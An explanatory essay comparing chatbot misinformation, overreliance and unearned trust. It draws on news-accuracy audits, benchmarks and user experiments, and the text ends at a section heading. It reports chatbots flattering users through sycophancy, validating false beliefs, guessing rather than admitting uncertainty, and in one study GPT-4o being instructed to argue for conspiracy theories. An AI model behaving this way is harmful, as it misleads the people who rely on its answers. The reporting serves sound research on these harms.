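# Misinformation, overreliance and unearned trust: which harm from conversational AI matters most

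## The three harms and how they are connected

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that converse with people. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict likely next words. People use them to look up facts, write letters and code, and get advice about health, law and money. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), an essay on chatbot errors, cites an Ipsos survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to find information.

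Chatbots can harm people by giving them false information. They can also harm people who depend on them too much or trust them more than their record justifies. Researchers disagree about which of these problems matters most, and some think all of them get too much attention. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because researchers can correctly describe the same incident as either misinformation or overreliance.

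### A wrong dose

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old, and the chatbot gives a figure twice the safe dose. The parent has used the chatbot for months, has found it helpful and expects it to be right. The parent gives the child that dose.

The error in the figure is a fact about the text, and it would be there even if nobody had read it. The parent's expectation is an attitude. Giving the medicine is an act, and only the act can hurt the child. For this reason, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, describes the harm as indirect in a discussion that includes wrong medical dosages as an example.

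*Misinformation* means false or misleading statements, whatever the intent behind them. A statement can mislead by what it leaves out. A chatbot that gives the right single dose but omits the daily maximum may also get a child poisoned. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Hallucinations happen because a likely sentence is not always true. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a model that has learned only from the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat". False answers can also come from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. If the parent had suggested the double dose, a sycophantic model might have confirmed it.

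*Reliability* is how often a system is right on a given kind of task, as measured by testing. One wrong dose is little evidence of it, since the chatbot might get 99 dosing questions in 100 right, or 60. Reliability varies a lot between tasks. Shao mentions a test using questions about science with a broad consensus, in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references, far fewer than in earlier studies.

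*Trust* is the user's expectation that the system will serve them well, and *calibration* is the match between that trust and the system's actual reliability. *Unearned trust* is trust higher than the system's demonstrated reliability on the task justifies. In the example, the parent's trust may have come from months of good recipes and well-written emails, which are poor evidence of reliability on children's medicine. If so, it was unearned before the parent asked about paracetamol, and would have been even if the chatbot had given the right dose. Similarly, a single wrong answer from a system with an excellent record on doses would not make the parent's trust unearned.

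*Reliance*, finally, is behaviour: accepting an answer, acting on it or handing over a task.

### The four outcomes of advice

A user can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be correct or wrong.

| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Appropriate reliance: the child gets the right dose | Underreliance: the child goes without a medicine that would have helped |
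| The answer is wrong | Overreliance: the child gets a double dose | Appropriate rejection: the parent reads the leaflet and ignores the chatbot |

Underreliance, or rejecting correct answers, gets less attention than overreliance but can be just as dangerous, as when a parent dismisses a correct warning to take a child to hospital. Researchers therefore need two *acceptance rates*, the share of wrong answers that users accept and the share of correct answers that they accept. If users accept 15 of 20 wrong answers, their acceptance rate for wrong answers is 75%. They could lower that rate to zero by rejecting everything, and only the acceptance rate for correct answers would show that they were also rejecting good advice.

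Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, observed both overreliance and underreliance, though with face-matching software rather than a chatbot. In one experiment, 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from software whose predictions were right 92.5% of the time. They saw the prediction immediately for half of the pairs and had to ask for it for the other half, which they did about a quarter of the time. When the prediction was correct, participants did better on the pairs for which they had seen it, but when it was wrong, they did better on the pairs for which they had not asked for it. Overall performance was about the same under both arrangements, so making the advice optional seems to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance.

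The table sorts answers by how they turned out, not by whether the user behaved sensibly. Take someone who would judge 80% of the pairs correctly alone, but who always follows the software, which is right 92.5% of the time. This person accepts every wrong prediction, the worst possible score for overreliance, yet gets more pairs right than by ignoring the software. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect recommendations. It also quotes a stricter definition from earlier research, which requires that the person could have made a better choice alone. Any figure for overreliance depends on which definition the researcher uses, and the first will usually give the higher number.

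More broadly, overreliance can also mean depending on a system more than its abilities warrant. In this sense it is a habit, so it doesn't fit in any single cell of the table. The parent who no longer reads leaflets at all has this habit, but may go for years without getting a wrong answer.

### Trusting and relying are different things

How much people trust a chatbot does not reliably match how much they rely on it, so a questionnaire about trust may not predict their behaviour.

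Liu and colleagues gave 77 participants a chatbot with plausible errors planted in its answers. Participants used it to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip, while software recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. The researchers then checked how far the errors had carried over into the finished work. Some participants doubted a piece of misinformation, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then used the misinformation anyway, which was one of several habits associated with high overreliance.

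Liu and colleagues take this to mean that participants trusted the chatbot in the end, but the study's design allows a different reading. They set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot to finish, and told them to work with it or risk a reduction in pay. Someone in that position may accept an answer they doubt because they have no time to check it. The parent with a crying child and no pharmacy open is in a similar position, and can give the dose while thinking it looks rather high.

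Trust without reliance is easier to picture. A nurse may trust a chatbot on doses and still look each one up because the hospital requires it. Kokje and colleagues, reviewing earlier face-matching research, describe an experiment in which participants trusted a computer's judgement more than another person's but performed about equally well with either. In another experiment they describe, participants took the computer's judgements into account after the experimenters had told them not to.

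Still, the two are connected. In another experiment that Kokje and colleagues recount, researchers varied what they told participants about the software's accuracy but kept its real accuracy the same. Participants followed the software more when they believed it was highly accurate. This is probably the clearest reason to treat unearned trust as a harm in its own right, because a company could increase reliance on its chatbot by making it seem more accurate, without changing its answers.

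### Where the ideas come from

Psychologists developed most of this vocabulary before chatbots existed, for autopilots, alarms and other automatic equipment. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation, which is relying on it when one should not, from *disuse*, which is neglecting it when it would help. These correspond closely to overreliance and underreliance. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See described trust as an attitude, the expectation that an automated agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which means low trust in an unreliable machine.

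Calibration is hard to measure because it requires knowing both what the user expects and how well the system performs. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea on whether their trust matched the performance of a system they used. People who trusted their system more were also more confident that they trusted it the right amount (the standardised coefficient was 0.63, a strong association). Rehman did not test the systems and calls this perceived calibration. The respondents may have been right, but someone with badly misplaced trust would presumably give the same answer, so researchers cannot find unearned trust by asking users whether they have it.

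Weidinger and colleagues applied these concerns to language models. They sorted 21 risks into six areas and separated misinformation from human-computer interaction harms, which arise when users trust a model too much or treat it as human. They marked the misinformation risks as "observed" and overreliance as only "anticipated". Those labels reflect the survey's date. It was finished in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when most chatbots in use did not run on language models.

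Misinformation and overreliance overlap in the examples Weidinger and colleagues invented to illustrate them. In their overreliance example, an anxious user asks for therapy and the chatbot falsely claims to be a fully qualified practitioner, which would serve equally well as an example of misinformation. Their misinformation example has a chatbot reassure a user with symptoms of an aneurysm that it is only a hangover, which does harm only if the user believes it and stays at home. They recognised the connection, arguing that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people are more likely to depend on it heavily and be caught out when it fails. Whether it is more hazardous depends on how quickly people's acceptance of a model's answers rises as its errors become rarer.

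### Errors and disinformation campaigns

*Disinformation* is false information created to mislead. People can use language models to produce it cheaply, for instance by generating hundreds of versions of a false story and picking the best. Disinformation is a serious problem, but the wrong dose is not an example of it, because nobody meant to mislead the parent.

In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao gives this as an example of unintended misinformation, since Google did not mean to deceive anyone. Shao counts such errors as misinformation under a broad definition, content that contradicts the best available evidence, but argues that they need their own remedies because much existing work on misinformation assumes a human communicator with beliefs and motives.

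Someone who reads a fake news story on social media may not know that a language model wrote it, so trust in chatbots doesn't affect whether they believe it. People who believe a chatbot's own errors often do so mainly because they trust the chatbot. Some cases are mixed, because models learn from web text that contains deliberate falsehoods and may repeat them. To the person asking the question, this looks like any other chatbot error, so it makes sense to count it as one.

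### How the MIT repository divides the ground

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the most comprehensive attempt to sort AI risks, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. The team, based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, started from a later version of the Weidinger classification and revised it until it covered the risks in the others, which produced 24 categories in seven domains. Five of the categories matter here. The percentages show how many of the source documents mention each category, and whether those documents attribute its risks to AI systems or to humans. The rest are mixed or unclear.

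| Category | What it contains | Documents | Cause: AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Incorrect output that nobody intended, and the false beliefs and bad decisions that follow | 37% | 87% / 4% |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised content that leaves people without a shared picture of the facts | 16% | 36% / 23% |
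| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Deliberate campaigns, propaganda and censorship | 51% | 11% / 72% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Trusting, relying on or humanising AI systems, and becoming dependent on them | 33% | 23% / 45% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing over important decisions, with a loss of control or of the ability to think for oneself | 34% | 24% / 26% |

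The last column shows that writers on AI risk nearly always attribute false information to the machine, but attribute overreliance to people about twice as often as to the machine. Yet the wrong dose would fit either category. Category 3.1 includes physical harm to people who make decisions based on false beliefs, and 5.1 includes harm from unsuitable use of AI in a medical emergency. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap, but they placed each risk in the single category that seemed most relevant. The wrong dose would have gone in 3.1 if a writer had stressed the number, and in 5.1 if the writer had stressed the parent.

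Category 5.1 is the biggest obstacle to comparing the three harms because it combines trust, reliance and emotional dependence. It includes a person who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, a lonely person who withdraws from friends in favour of a chatbot, and a victim of someone who exploits trust in a chatbot to collect personal data. These people have different problems, and the lonely person may never have received a false answer. Slattery and colleagues discuss miscalibrated trust in their longer description of 5.1 but don't give it its own category. Category 5.1 also doesn't cover everything that people mean by overreliance, because the gradual loss of skill from leaving one's thinking to a machine falls under 5.2.

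This limits any ranking that uses the categories, including the severity ratings that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected from 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If one expert rates 5.1 with medical advice in mind and another with artificial companions in mind, the average of their ratings describes neither risk. No score for 5.1, high or low, could establish whether unearned trust is worse than misinformation.

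The repository also cannot settle by itself which harm matters most. The share of documents that mention a risk measures how much attention writers have paid to it. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are. They also did not record how one risk affects another, and comparing these three harms depends mostly on those effects.

### What "most important" can mean

People who call one of these harms the most important may mean that it is the most frequent, the most severe, or the most worth acting on.

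Frequency is the easiest of these to misread. On the narrow definition, every case of overreliance involves a wrong answer that someone accepted, but there are also many wrong answers that users doubt or never read. So by definition there are always at least as many cases of misinformation as of overreliance. A count showing this is not evidence about how chatbots or their users behave. Counting unearned trust would require a unit other than answers, because a person holds trust over time.

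Severity tends to favour the opposite conclusion. A wrong dose that the parent ignores does little or no damage, so the average wrong answer that someone accepts must be worse than the average wrong answer. Severity can mean either the damage in a typical case or the worst that might plausibly happen. Most chatbot errors about medicine may confuse the user for a few minutes, and a very few may kill. Risk managers usually deal with this by combining likelihood and impact. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood and putting effort into each in proportion to its expected harm.

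Even so, a ranking by expected harm does not identify the best place to intervene, because a common and serious harm may have no known cheap remedy while a smaller one has an easy fix. In the case of the wrong dose, the developer could remove the falsehood by improving the model's answers about medicines. The company could lower trust by no longer advertising the chatbot in ways that suggest medical competence. The developer could also have the chatbot show the official leaflet beside any figure it gives, or the parent could check the bottle, and reading either would change what the parent does with the answer. Any one of these measures might have prevented the overdose, so credit for preventing it cannot be divided neatly among the three harms. It is more practical to compare the measures by how much harm each would prevent, what it would cost, and how many correct answers it would lead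 people to reject.

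## The case that false answers are the main harm

People who think false answers are the main harm would start with the figure on the parent's screen. If it had been right, the child would have been fine even if the parent had trusted the chatbot blindly. Broadcasters and fact-checkers tend to see the problem this way. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of chatbots' answers about the news by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, lists four demands. The first is that developers rapidly reduce errors, and the last is that audiences be taught about the limits of chatbots.

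The point about the figure doesn't settle much on its own, because the parent's acceptance was as necessary for the harm as the error was. The case therefore also depends on the claims that users often can't tell a false answer from a true one and that one model can repeat its errors to a very large number of people.

The first claim is plausible because people mostly ask questions when they don't know the answer. The UK consumer organisation Which? asked several chatbots about travel. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT answered that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Schengen states, but the rule applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. A traveller would have to know the rules already to doubt either answer.

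Many chatbots give links that users could use to check answers. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them. Some users who don't check could easily do so, such as the lawyers who have filed invented citations in court, so the claim that users can't easily check answers holds for many questions but not all.

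False answers from conversational AI can reach many people. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) found that 38% of people surveyed in nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week. The 2025 figure was 24%, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026), though that survey covered only six countries. A chatbot with the wrong dose for a drug may give it to everyone who asks, whereas a doctor who misremembers the dose endangers only that doctor's patients, and other doctors make different mistakes. If a model answers 100 million factual questions a day and gets 1% of them badly wrong, it produces a million bad answers daily.

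However, chatbots don't always repeat an error. For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent. An error that comes and goes reaches fewer people but is harder for a developer to find.

### Why chatbots produce fluent falsehoods

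A language model learns grammar, tone and the usual form of an answer very well because those patterns recur constantly in its training text. A particular date or dose may appear there only a few times, or never, but the model will still produce an answer in that form, so its false answers are usually as well written as its true ones.

The way developers grade models probably makes this worse. The EBU and BBC quote a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being correct then scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so a model that guesses can expect a higher score.

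A penalty for wrong answers means that guessing can lower the expected score. If each wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong, and with a penalty of three points, the guess must be more than 75% likely to be right.

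Most chatbots can now search the web, which helps with recent events but can carry the faults of their sources into their answers. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article. Google's Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as a serious source. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots using material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

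Search also seems to have made chatbots more likely to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about the news in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the EBU and BBC. NewsGuard considered the drop in refusals one cause of a rise in false answers over the same period.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The EBU and BBC study is one of the largest tests of chatbots on the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a slant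 that the cited source doesn't contain. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, so the 45% figure shouldn't be read as the share that were false. Sourcing problems were more common, at 31%, and included missing links and links to pages that didn't support the claim. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other chatbot had them in more than 24%, but the rate of significant accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four. Many of the factual errors were out-of-date facts. For example, when asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis, even though it also said he had died on April 21.

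The average also depends heavily on which questions were asked. The journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions that mix fact with judgement. The broadcasters also told the chatbots to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. They have an interest in how chatbots treat that material, and their journalists, though well placed to spot errors, may have been stricter than a typical reader.

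Chatbots were already improving. The BBC had run a smaller version of the test six months earlier, and between that test and the BBC's part of the new one, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a repeat. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures, which are for models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash that the companies have since replaced.

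In a more recent test of news and civic questions, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers on topics relevant to the 2026 US midterm elections contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or number. AI judges marked the answers, after Forum AI had adjusted them until they agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. The remaining 14% disagreement is large relative to a 30% error rate, so the figure is approximate.

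Full Fact asked chatbots 22 questions, some simple and some on contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were outdated information and missing caveats. For example, some answers presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the country. Someone who follows such an answer could lose a benefit or miss a deadline.

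NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tried to catch out six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. A famous falsehood is probably easier for a chatbot than an obscure rule change, because journalists have already published corrections for it to find.

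### Factual recall and ordinary use

Other tests measure what a model can recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for refusals, so it can range from −100 to 100.

Scores have risen quickly. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) released the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the rest. The improvement is larger than the difference in scores, because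 the newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of more than 50%, although only about one in eight of its answers is wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% because it rarely guesses when it can't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the next lowest rates, at 8%. A model that knows very little can still have a low rate if it declines most of the questions it can't answer.

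Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview shows the same trade-off on questions taken from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. It answered 12.1% incorrectly and said "unsure" to 55.2%, according to hugobowne's summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. A user would find the model unhelpful on more than half of these questions but would rarely form a false belief.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary answers are wrong. Test designers look for questions that models fail, because those questions separate good models from bad ones. Suppose a model gets 2% of 10,000 everyday questions wrong. On a test made of those 200 failures and 200 of the successes, its error rate would be 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on safety tests built around cases that earlier models had handled badly "are not representative of average production traffic".

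Figures for ordinary use are scarcer, and companies control most of them. OpenAI published some for the GPT-5 models it released in 2025, based on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. The version that reasons before answering made at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of answers, compared with 11.6% for the faster version and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is close to the rate of accuracy problems the broadcasters found when ChatGPT ran on that model, so their questions may not have been much harder than everyday ones, although the two teams defined errors differently.

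Even at a major-error rate of 4.8%, someone who asked 20 questions would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one answer with a major error if errors were independent (1 − 0.952²⁰).

Later models are probably more accurate, but it is hard to know by how much. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). It is unclear from a percentage reduction how many false claims remain. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had given "barely any details" about its hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026, and had not even disclosed the number of questions.

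### Whether false answers change beliefs

An error rate matters only if people believe the errors. The most direct evidence that they do comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. Each person then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again.

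The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI system with web access checked the model's factual claims, about 40 per conversation, and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | Average accuracy of claims: for / against |
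|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 points | −11.2 points | 90 / 91 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy beliefs as at reducing them, and OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. Arguing against a theory did produce more large shifts in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the arguments for their theory as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. They evidently did not notice that these conversations were less accurate.

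The effects were reversible. After the conversations in favour of a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and the AI then corrected its specific false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately and with an explicit warning, and someone who gets a false answer at home will usually receive neither.

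Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half and left debunking about as strong. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory. In many of these, it began to do so but ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it was much less persuasive than it was without the instruction.

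This supports the view that developers can reduce harm by working on the answers, but it applies less well to unintentional errors. The researchers had told the model to persuade people of something doubtful, so it could do better by leaving out claims it had the information to avoid. An instruction to be accurate can't supply a correct dose that the model never learned. The researchers also chose undecided participants and measured their beliefs straight after the conversation, not what they did later. Experiments on political opinions have often found much smaller effects.

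How much participants trusted AI beforehand made no consistent difference to the results. If falsehoods persuaded people because of misplaced trust, the more trusting participants should have been easier to mislead. The test was exploratory and used a single question about trust in AI generally, so it can't rule out a role for trust in particular settings such as medicine. But it suggests that a false argument can persuade people who don't especially trust the chatbot.

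### What error counts leave out

Costello and colleagues measured belief directly, but nearly all the error rates come from tests without users. Journalists or software marked the answers, and nobody recorded whether a reader would have believed them. A wrong earthquake death toll and a wrong dose each count as one error, though their consequences could differ greatly. Sourcing faults, the largest group in the EBU and BBC study, may harm the publisher a chatbot misquotes more than the reader, who usually won't open the link.

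People can also learn from a system that makes mistakes. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search (2025)* states its finding in its title, so a chatbot with an appreciable error rate may still leave its users better informed than they were. A fair estimate of harm would compare the chatbot's errors with those in what people would have read instead.

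Counting false statements also misses answers that mislead with true ones. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, a model arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. The model could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but still lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories, especially under gradual or sympathetic questioning. Such answers are still misinformation, but a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would pass most of them.

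Many harmful replies don't introduce a falsehood, which is a more awkward problem for the case. Instead, the chatbot agrees with a false belief the user already holds, and records of real chats suggest that this is more common than the chatbot making one up. Suppose someone writes that their neighbours are spying on them through the walls, and the chatbot replies that they are right to be worried. The user already believed this, so it seems odd to describe the harm as false information reaching someone who couldn't check it.

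Defenders of the case can reply that validating a false belief is itself misinformation. It fits the broad definition in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, since telling someone that a false belief is right contradicts the best available evidence as much as inventing a fact does. The EBU and BBC seem to agree, since the toolkit they published with their study lists sycophancy among the faults of chatbots' news answers. Validation can also change what people believe. Participants in the conspiracy experiments chose theories they already half believed, and a chatbot that supported the theory strengthened their belief a good deal.

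The reply is convincing when the chatbot affirms a factual claim, but less so when the chatbot only sympathises with the user's fear or helps plan a confrontation with the neighbours without comment. If misinformation included everything the chatbot failed to say in those cases, almost any bad advice would qualify, and false answers would be the main harm largely by definition.

The wider definition also weakens the link between the harm and the published error rates. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can answer questions correctly, not whether it will contradict a user who is wrong. Anthropic tests that separately, and Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of the false premises in a deliberately difficult set. Answering correctly and contradicting a user are different abilities, so a model could get every factual question right and still go along with the other 20% of those premises.

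## The case that overreliance is the main harm

For people who think overreliance is the main harm, the important fact in the paracetamol example is that the parent could have read the leaflet in the box. They expect chatbots to keep making some errors, however good they get. But an unreliable system can cause harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out.

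In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring and reducing overreliance should become a central aim for those who study and deploy language models. They use the broad definition of overreliance, which covers both accepting wrong answers and handing over decisions that people should make themselves. In the short term, a doctor may follow an incorrect diagnosis or a programmer may release code with a security hole. Over time, the doctor may lose the ability to diagnose. Hospitals or banks that all use the same model may also fail in the same way at the same time.

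One objection is that the problem will shrink as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that a more capable model's errors are harder to spot because its answers are more convincing, and that people will still have to oversee such models for legal and social reasons. Others object that there is little evidence of widespread harm. Ibrahim and colleagues agree that the evidence is thin, but partly blame poor measures. Older experiments gave people a single recommendation to accept or reject, so they could miss the influence of a long conversation, in which someone may adopt a chatbot's framing of a problem and still reject its conclusion. Poor measures are a fair reason not to be reassured by the lack of evidence, but they aren't evidence of harm. Most of the relevant experiments have appeared since their paper.

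### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know something can say so, which is often safest. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when a chatbot is available in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. They could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time.

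In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from the first. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3 a reminder of these terms appeared with every question, and in Study 4 the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results.

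| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer: without AI / with AI | Answered correctly: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

In Study 4, when no money was at stake, about 38% of answers were wrong without the chatbot and 92% with it. Participants were also much more confident with the chatbot. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without the chatbot and 76 with it. When money was at stake, the figures were 38 and 74.

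Paying for accuracy helped a little. When money was at stake in Study 3, participants consulted the chatbot on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. Money had a small effect or none on how often people said "I don't know", with or without the chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people readier to say it, but less so if they had the chatbot, and they found no sign of that difference. The chatbot had a very large effect on how often people said it, with or without money. Under the payment rule, the average participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the chatbot and about 36 cents with it.

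The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of overreliance than the fall in "I don't know" answers. If the chatbot had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of correct answers would have stayed at about 28%. It fell to about 9% when no money was at stake, so people must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. This is overreliance even on the stricter definition, since they would have done better alone.

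The experiments can't show how much harm this tendency does in ordinary life, because real advice is usually much better. Marcoccia and colleagues say they made the advice bad because following AI advice is usually rational. Someone who can answer only 28% of the questions alone gains by following any adviser who is right more often than that, and most people have used chatbots that are. The researchers also tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Deferring to one of those models to the same degree would probably have raised people's scores. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they used only film details and small sums of money, and that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the advice is usually right.

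The confidence ratings suggest a different reading of the result, in which unearned trust is the root problem and overreliance results from it. Under the payment rule, someone who is 74% confident can expect to gain by answering, and the participants with the chatbot nearly always answered. Their decision was reasonable given what they believed, but they were too sure of their answers. Marcoccia and colleagues leave the mechanism open. People may have trusted the chatbot, but having an answer on the screen may also have made it feel easier to commit to one.

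### When the chatbot is right half the time

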